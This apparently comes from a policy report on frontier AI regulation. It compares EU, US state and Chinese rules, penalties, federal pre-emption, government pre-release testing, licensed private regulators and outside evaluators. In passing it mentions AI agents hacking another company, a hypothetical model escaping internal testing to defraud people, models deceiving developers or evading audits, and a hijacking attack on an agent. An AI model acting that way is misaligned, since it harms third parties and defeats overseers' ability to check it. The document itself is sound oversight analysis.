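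Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. Normally every three months, they must send summaries of the risks from using models internally to the state. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Incident reports cover only "critical safety incidents", which must involve death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An incident in which an agent hacks another company, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026, would not necessarily qualify.

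The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final version of the RAISE Act, also forbids a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and nothing about the model's safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

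Illinois has the same filing requirement and adds an annual audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond what the other two states require. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits any financial interest between the developer and the auditor, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The state and the public receive a redacted copy. As under the White House Accord, an audit can find full compliance with weak rules.

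| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Enforceable since 2 August 2026; models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Models under the strictest duties | Above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Above 10^26 operations, from developers with revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
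| Main duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft | Publish and follow a framework; publish risk summaries | Same as California, plus registration | Same as California, plus registration and an annual audit |
| Deadline for incident reports | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
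| Express power to halt a release | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty for the main duties | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California, Illinois and New York also require a developer to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table's last row.

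### China's rules on public AI services

China controls the launch of public AI services more directly. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Companies generally need to do both before launching a public chatbot.

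The measures have no computing threshold, so they cover small models as well as frontier AI. Officials can inspect a service and require its provider to explain the training data and algorithms. They can order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious. Separate rules in force since September 2025 require providers to label AI-generated content.

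Much of this regulation concerns the content that services provide to the public. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that threatens the state. They also have more familiar duties on discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company might therefore keep a model that could help attack computer networks inside its laboratory without putting it through the assessment. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call for stronger monitoring of AI risks, but they do not set capability thresholds like those in developers' safety frameworks.

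### When a fine deters

A fine deters a company that cares only about money when

*p* × *F* > *g*

where *p* is the probability that the authority detects and punishes the breach, *F* is the fine and *g* is what the company gains from the breach. A large fine can make up for a low chance of detection, but a small one may fail even if detection is certain.

The maximum EU fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for any developer with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

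Suppose this developer would gain €100 million by releasing a model before finishing the required risk assessment. With a fine of €600 million, it would lose money on average if the chance of punishment were above one in six, or about 17%. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes. That fine cannot offset a gain of that size even if the state is certain to catch the company.

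New York's legislature had originally set maximum penalties ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment reduced them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even the original $10 million would have been far too small in this example.

Penalties can accumulate if a developer commits several violations. If we treat a dollar and a euro as equal for simplicity, it would take more than 100 violations at California's maximum penalty to outweigh the €100 million gain. In New York and Illinois, it would take 35, because the maximum penalty is higher for later violations. A prosecutor might be able to divide a long period of concealment into many violations, but the laws do not explain how to count them.

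The EU figure is also only a maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. With an expected fine of a tenth of the maximum, €60 million, the company would profit from the breach even if it were certain to be caught.

Losing access to the EU market may deter a company more than the fine. If a quarter of the company's €20 billion turnover came from the EU and depended on the model, withdrawing the model there would cost about €600 million in sales in a little over six weeks. The American laws have no equivalent, although a developer could still lose customers or investors if a violation became public.

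### What officials know, and where their power ends

Regulators need information to catch a breach, and most of it comes from the company they supervise. In the three American states, developers write the framework, the risk summaries and the incident reports, and may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and security. California and Illinois have specific protections for employees who report a substantial danger or a violation, but these cover only staff who work on the risk of critical incidents. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The EU's power to examine a model directly is an improvement, as long as the Commission has staff with the expertise to use it.

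Those people are scarce, and the World Internet Conference's assessment found that technical evaluation was a common weak point. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering the laws, which provides money, but the states must still compete with developers for experts. The EU can bring in outsiders but must consider whether they have had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. Evaluators who already work inside developers have some of the most useful experience, but their contracts may count against them.

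Geography limits what an order can achieve. A developer can leave the European market and keep training and selling its model elsewhere. If it has published the model's weights, a recall can remove the official version but not the copies on other people's computers. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so a developer elsewhere can avoid it only by staying out of New York. Few large companies would want to do that, so even a single state has some influence beyond its borders.

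Legislation is also slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 2026. Illinois's first audits are not due until 2028. Legislatures can reduce the delay by letting an agency fill in the details. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's new office can make its own rules, and that the act specifically allows it to consider additional reporting requirements. California gave its Office of Emergency Services much narrower powers.

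### Compelling disclosure and ordering a stop

Supporters of state regulation reply that, whatever its weaknesses, only a state can force an unwilling developer to disclose information or stop. A developer can end a voluntary arrangement with an evaluator, and a contract binds only a company that agreed to it. But a state has these powers only if its laws grant them.

The reply is largely right about disclosure. All three American laws penalize missing documents and false statements, which no voluntary framework can do by itself. But how much officials can examine varies greatly. The EU can demand a model's weights and test the model. The American laws mostly give officials the developer's own account, and none gives them a right to run their own tests, though Illinois at least requires someone outside the company to check.

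States have less power to order a developer to stop training or offering a model. The EU can keep a model off its market and China can suspend a public service, but the American laws do not give officials an express power to block a release. A developer can be penalized for breaking its framework while the model stays on sale. Amodei's proposal for a government that can block or reverse unsafe releases would therefore require new law in the United States. Even the EU's listed measures concern models on the market more than models in development. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a serious risk, which might affect training or internal use, but Article 93 doesn't mention stopping a training run.

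### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Congress could replace the state laws with a national one. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, conflicting state law. California's SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. All three states also let developers meet certain duties by following an equivalent federal standard, once officials have approved it.

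The technology industry wants one set of AI rules for the whole country. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that, by the Computer & Communications Industry Association's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. The association estimates that pre-empting state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That estimate depends on the association's assumptions. It is also a poor guide to the cost of frontier AI laws, because the three state laws have nearly the same definitions and a developer could meet most of their requirements with one framework, a 72-hour reporting system and an annual audit.

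Opponents of federal preemption argue that states can act while Congress does not. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants states to test different approaches and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he objects to a proposed three-year limit on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections.

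Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as pre-empted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC arguing that neither the president nor the agency has the authority to pre-empt these laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the federal government can ask a court to strike one down.

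Political pressure may block or weaken state AI laws without a court ruling. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia's bill, which resembled SB 53, passed a Utah House committee without opposition. The White House then sent the state's Senate leader a letter saying it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. This sequence suggests that the letter mattered, but does not prove that the bill would otherwise have passed. Colorado also replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one before courts had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

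The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the core of all three state laws. In November 2026 one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a "floor" instead, under which more protective state laws would survive. Her party had just won both chambers of Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Democratic majorities make a complete ban on state rules less likely, though Trump can still veto a bill.

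Under a federal floor, courts or officials would have to decide which law is more protective. A 72-hour reporting deadline is stricter than a 15-day one, for example, but a state with the shorter deadline might require reports on fewer kinds of incident. Developers would still face more than one set of rules, which is what the industry wants pre-emption to prevent.

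## Co-governance: rules and tests shared by states and developers

The EU's AI Act gives little detail on how developers should assess and reduce systemic risks. Independent experts, with developers taking part, wrote a code of practice that provides this detail. Governments and developers also share oversight when state institutes test models before release. Several American proposals would go further by having the state license private bodies to regulate developers.

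### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting and appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead four working groups and write the text. About 1,000 participants contributed, among them developers, smaller companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

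Participants did not all have the same access, because developers attended separate workshops with the experts. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave large technology companies too much influence. The experts needed to know which measures developers could carry out, but a developer that explains why a measure is impractical is also lobbying against it, and outsiders may struggle to distinguish the explanation from the lobbying.

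The list of compulsory risks narrowed between drafts. Early drafts required every developer of a systemic-risk model to assess large-scale discrimination, but the third draft made this optional. Under the final code, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights, so the code can still cover discrimination. The number of safety and security commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final code, partly because the experts merged some of them.

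The final code requires much of what developers had already promised in their own safety frameworks, and leaves each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. A signatory must also send its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, which has legal powers. The code sets deadlines for the Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay", from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

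More than two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

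Signing the code changes how a developer proves that it complies with the Act, but not what the Act requires. The Commission mainly checks whether a signatory is following the code, and takes its commitments into account when setting a fine. Meta, which did not sign, must show by other means that it meets the same legal duties, and can expect more requests for information. Signing does not give a developer a legal presumption that it complies. Only formal European technical standards can provide that, and the code is meant to fill the gap until they exist.

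The Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the code was late or inadequate, so developers that wanted a say had good reason to take part in the drafting. In August 2025 the Commission and the member states judged the code adequate. The parties therefore set the standards together, under the threat of imposed rules. Developers still gather most of the information, judge it first and decide when to release their models. The Commission has been able to check their judgement and enforce the Act only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet on whether signatories behave more safely than Meta.

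### Government tests before release

The United States and Britain test frontier models by agreement with developers. The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The UK AI Security Institute, also founded in 2023, has similar voluntary arrangements.

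Developers and the government each contribute something the other lacks. Developers often give versions of a model with reduced or no safeguards to CAISI, which can then test what the model could do for someone who got past its protections. The government can bring in specialists from across its agencies and test in classified settings. Without this help, a company cannot easily tell whether a chatbot's answer about a nerve agent contains something that weapons experts keep secret.

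The developer chooses whether to give government testers a model. The testers gather information about the dangers they specialise in and assess it with the developer's staff. The developer then decides whether to release the model, because neither institute has the legal power to block the release or impose a penalty.

When a test goes badly, the testers usually report the problem privately and the developer fixes it. In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. By OpenAI's account, an attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of that computer in about half of attempts, and the company fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. These cases show that government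 testers can find faults that a well-resourced company has missed. But the faults were fairly easy to fix, and OpenAI had every reason to fix them. A finding that a model was too dangerous to sell would be a harder test of the arrangement, which would not oblige the company to agree.

The government's role in testing has also been unstable. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that CAISI still lacks permanent legal standing, and that one director, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days because of White House concern about his ties to the company. In June 2026 administration officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments, which had been the public's main official source of information about the test results. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports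 that security officials wanted more say over testing, and that OpenAI was among the companies that supported preserving CAISI's power. A developer may value a civilian examiner because it is competent, or because it is less likely than a security agency to cause delay.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created a second testing arrangement, run by security agencies. Officials were to develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to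 other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before a public launch. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some in the industry had pushed for 14. The final order bars using this section to require licensing or approval of new models, and it sets no penalty for developers that stay out. On paper, the state sets the threshold, tests the model and judges it, while the developer decides whether to submit the model and whether to release it.

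Events that month made the review look less voluntary. On 12 June the government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic disabled two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic give some trusted American organisations access to Mythos 5.

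The White House then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cites a memo in which Sam Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI agreed in order to reach a public launch, but said it did not want the process to become permanent. Altman wrote publicly that extensive testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

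Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* reports that a White House official later denied to CNBC that the government approves or rejects releases, and said that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models. This fits the text of the order. But OpenAI had just seen a government order take a rival's best products off the market. A company in that position can refuse a request, but it has to consider what other powers officials might use. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, accepted that governments should be able to recall dangerous models but called the handling of Fable "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

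The White House completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Developers at a White House meeting the next day agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but much of the industry still did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

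Citing unnamed sources, *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Open models are a large omission, because a developer cannot recall weights it has published. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, which makes participation hard to check. The good reasons for keeping a test of hacking ability secret apply much less to the names of the participants, or to the rules for choosing who gets a model early.

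By late September the administration had moved towards self-policing under the White House Accord, which Crowell & Moring describe as apparently the opposite direction from the June order. The government can change its approach this quickly because neither arrangement is set out in statute.

### Who oversees, and who gets the work

The state can also delegate much of its role to private bodies. American proposals differ widely on how far to go. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares five of them on who should have primary oversight and who should be given tasks.

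OpenAI's 2023 proposal kept oversight almost entirely inside the company. Its own teams would track risks and secure the models, a board shared with Microsoft would decide on deployment, and outsiders would do some of the testing. Zero Trust AI Governance, a 2023 proposal from the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups, was at the other extreme. Under it, Congress and federal agencies would set and enforce the rules, developers would have to prove that they complied, and independent auditors would have full access to data. The other three proposals were an academic paper on frontier regulation, a framework from members of Congress, and SB 1047, a California bill that was vetoed.

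Most of the five assumed a supply of skilled people and established processes, but they did not agree on which techniques work best against the risks. This matters particularly when a government delegates testing to a private body. A government can hire someone to check a lorry's brakes because everyone knows what working brakes do. If experts disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe, the private body has to define the standard as well as apply it.

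### Dean Ball's licensed regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for delegation. A legislature would set up a commission to license private regulators with technical expertise and independence from the industry. A developer could choose one of these regulators, or none. Each regulator would write safety and security standards, certify the developers that met them and audit those developers every year.

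In return for joining, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing a model. American tort law otherwise lets people sue whoever wrongfully caused them injury or loss. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, where victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He argues that intelligence has so many uses that a developer could be blamed for almost anything, and that judges and juries without expertise would end up setting the industry's standards case by case.

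A developer loses the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the protection never covers harm from the company's own use of a model. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes during internal testing and defrauds people. A developer whose agents broke out of a test and hacked another company would therefore still face lawsuits. Ball also suggests that legislators could withhold full protection for the largest disasters, such as those causing more than $500 million in damage.

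The commission would audit the private regulators and renew their licences. It could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every developer that regulator had certified would then lose its protection. The state would thus choose and dismiss the overseers, while private bodies would do most of the standard-setting, inspection and judging. The developer would still decide whether to release a model, at the risk of losing its certificate.

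Ball's main source was *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper proposes requiring companies to buy regulation from a licensed private regulator, which they can choose and later switch. Governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and regulators compete to find the cheapest effective way of achieving them. Ball makes joining voluntary, so a cautious developer may sign up while a careless one stays outside. Without protection, the careless developer would be easier to sue, but a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe could cause more damage than the company could pay for.

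Both plans depend on the hope that private bodies would be more inventive than a government agency. Ball expects these bodies to use AI to write tests and monitor companies, and imagines specialist regulators for open models or robotics. These hopes are reasonable, but nobody has yet run such a market for frontier AI.

### California removes the legal protection

California first considered a bill close to Ball's plan but ended with something much milder. SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private certifiers of AI models. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become a certifier. Ball was a fellow there. Certification would have protected a developer from claims for injury or property damage unless its misconduct was intentional. This protection was broader than the one Ball proposed, which did not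 cover recklessness or the developer's own use.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for legislators, described a hypothetical case in which a company puts a certified driving system in its cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian, and the family can sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee's analysts argued that a developer with immunity would have little reason to look for new dangers once it was certified. Business groups and consumer lawyers both opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce found its terms vague and wanted industry to have a role in the certifying bodies, while the lawyers objected to taking away victims' rights.

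McNerney first agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, though a victim could rebut this presumption with evidence. By June 2026 the bill had changed again. *SB 813* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version with a seven-member state commission that would publish minimum and advanced safety standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not master every industry that uses AI.

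The version that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 omits the commission and the legal protection. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish by January 2028 criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending or removing them. Developers do not have to hire these organisations, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary and flexible. The organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. A court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not settle the case. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reports.

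California has therefore kept the licence but dropped the incentive, so demand for verification will have to come from elsewhere, such as customers who want reassurance or developers that need auditors under the Illinois law or the White House Accord. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would create demand by making verification compulsory. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, large developers would have to hire a federally licensed organisation twice a year and show it unredacted material, and CAISI could refer problems to the attorney general.

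### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's position has changed considerably since its 2023 proposal. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of Trump's order, proposes a compulsory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI would also certify private assessors, who would periodically examine matters such as security and how far AI is automating AI research. A separate auditor would check each year whether the developer was following the rules. Unlike Ball, OpenAI rejects blanket protection from liability. It also wants the federal framework to replace state laws on the same risks.

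The state would gain a guaranteed right to test models, but not to stop a release. CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Anthropic's rival proposal, published eight days later, included the power to block a release.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on the blueprint of the same name, Khan (2026) argues that the duties the blueprint lists must be carried out in sequence for it to work, and that the early steps are missing. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself, and "severe risk" has no definition. Congress could pre-empt state laws in a day, but the tests and assessors meant to replace them could take years to develop, so developers might face neither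 for a time.

Her other main criticism concerns the deadline. CAISI's evaluation would constrain developers only when the agency had enough staff to finish on time. Congress could make a compulsory test optional in practice by cutting the budget, without changing the law. OpenAI asks for funding, faster hiring and a gradual build-up of duties, which would help. But the blueprint lets developers proceed if the government misses the deadline, so the industry has little reason to care whether CAISI is well funded.

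### Would private regulators compete on leniency?

The central objection to licensed private regulators is that developers would choose the easiest one. The California Senate committee's analysts called this a race to the bottom, since a certifier that needs clients has a reason to lower its standards. Credit ratings are the closest precedent. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the companies that issue the debt usually pay for the rating. American regulators relied on ratings from approved agencies to decide what banks and funds could safely hold. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top grade to huge numbers of securities built from risky mortgages. The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

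Bad forecasting could explain part of that failure. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested the effect of competition more directly. They found that as Fitch gained market share, corporate bond ratings from the two dominant agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, became more generous and worse at predicting default. This is strong evidence for the objection, because the extra competition that Ball, like Hadfield and Clark, counts on as a benefit made the ratings less accurate.

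Ball's main safeguard is the shared loss of protection. Suppose each client of a lenient regulator has a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs the regulator its licence. A developer that is the only client has a 2% chance of losing its protection. If five developers use the same regulator and their risks are independent, each has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.02)^5 ≈ 9.6%

because any one of them can bring the regulator down. A careful developer would therefore avoid a regulator with careless clients. Rating agencies' customers faced no such penalty for choosing a generous agency.

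The calculation assumes that the state will revoke the licence. If all five leading developers used one regulator, revocation would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once, and officials might hesitate. If they followed through only one time in ten, each developer's risk would fall to about 1%, less than a lone client faces under strict enforcement. Developers might then be safest sharing a regulator with as many others as possible. Accounting has faced a similar problem. The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 left only four large audit firms, which gave prosecutors reason to avoid destroying another. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct. A commission could more credibly threaten milder penalties, such as fines on the regulator.

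Boeing's 737 MAX shows that delegated oversight can fail even when regulators aren't competing for a company's business. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft on the government's behalf. These employees certified much of the 737 MAX, including flight-control software that played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A House of Representatives investigation found that Boeing had not told key FAA officials enough about how powerful the software had become. It also cited a 2016 company survey in which 39% of the employees who did this approval work said they felt undue pressure. The weakness was that the people doing the checking worked for the company, and the FAA no longer knew enough about what they were approving.

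The plans for private regulators address part of this. Ball's regulators would be separate organisations, and he suggests making staff sell their shares in developers, limiting how many come from the industry and keeping recent industry employees off the boards. California's law requires approved organisations to be independent of the company they assess in both operations and management. After the crashes, Congress similarly gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees could act on its behalf and prohibited interference with their work.

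Independence rules do not stop the state from losing expertise. A commission that renews licences has to be able to recognise a poor audit, so it needs some of the same scarce experts as the private regulators. If the government must hire them anyway, delegation saves less than it appears. Khan points out that with roughly five frontier developers to examine, a government-run assessment could be both faster and more independent than a new private industry.

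## Outside evaluators: access, independence and the right to publish

Several private organisations already examine frontier AI without a licence from any state. They include METR, the non-profit that compared developers' safety frameworks, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models might work against their developers' intentions. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported outside evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work for OpenAI, Anthropic and others as informal pilots. It quotes the evaluators as saying they could not reliably judge GPT-4 without testing the final version and training the model further themselves.

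In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside the companies. How much others can rely on these evaluators depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see and publish, and on what they stand to lose by reporting bad news.

### Regulator, intermediary and target

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) divides regulation among three parties. A regulator sets rules for a target, and an intermediary helps the regulator influence the target, for instance by inspecting it or certifying that it complies. Regulators use intermediaries to supply what they lack themselves, such as expertise, staff or credibility. None of the three has to be a government. The Marine Stewardship Council acts as a regulator when it writes its standard for fisheries, and the independent certifiers who assess a fishery are its intermediaries.

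Illinois's audit law lets a developer hire its own auditor, but the state requires the audit and receives a copy. Fisheries similarly choose and pay their certifiers, but someone else wrote the standard, and a certifier that is too lax can lose its accreditation.

When a developer invites an evaluator in without such a law, the developer takes over most of the regulator's role. It writes the safety framework, picks the evaluator and decides by contract what the evaluator may see. No official has a duty to act on the findings. The evaluator helps gather and judge information, but has no say over whether a model goes ahead and cannot impose a penalty. It can put pressure on the developer mainly by telling the public what it found, so the right to publish matters much more here than for an auditor who reports to a regulator. The White House Accord does little to change this, because it lets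 each company choose the auditor and the method.

### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator's report is easier to interpret if readers know how thorough the evaluation was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. A level measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the safety of the company, so an audit could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo, and therefore have an interest in demand for them.

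| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can still miss | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, used from outside, and some internal information about it | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of logs, computing records, internal safety documents and staff from several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
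| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any system, process or decision | Collusion, or deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Completely new ways of evading checks | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor relies largely on what the company says. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model being tested is the one customers use. At AAL-3, the auditor could confirm that the company had run no secret training above an agreed size. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that the company is trying to cheat, as the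 United States and China might assume of each other under a treaty.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. They recommended that level as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading companies. For the AAL-3 and AAL-4 dates, they assumed large investments in the necessary technology. They roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

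The main argument for climbing the scale is that an auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company's overall safety. A developer's public chatbot may be well protected while its staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Engineers may loosen a filter a week after the audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may carry them out in small steps when someone connects it to other software. The company may also protect its product well but its weights poorly. An evaluator who examines one model for a few weeks would miss most of these problems.

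### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's agreements

Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators on 15 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Middle-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Top-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

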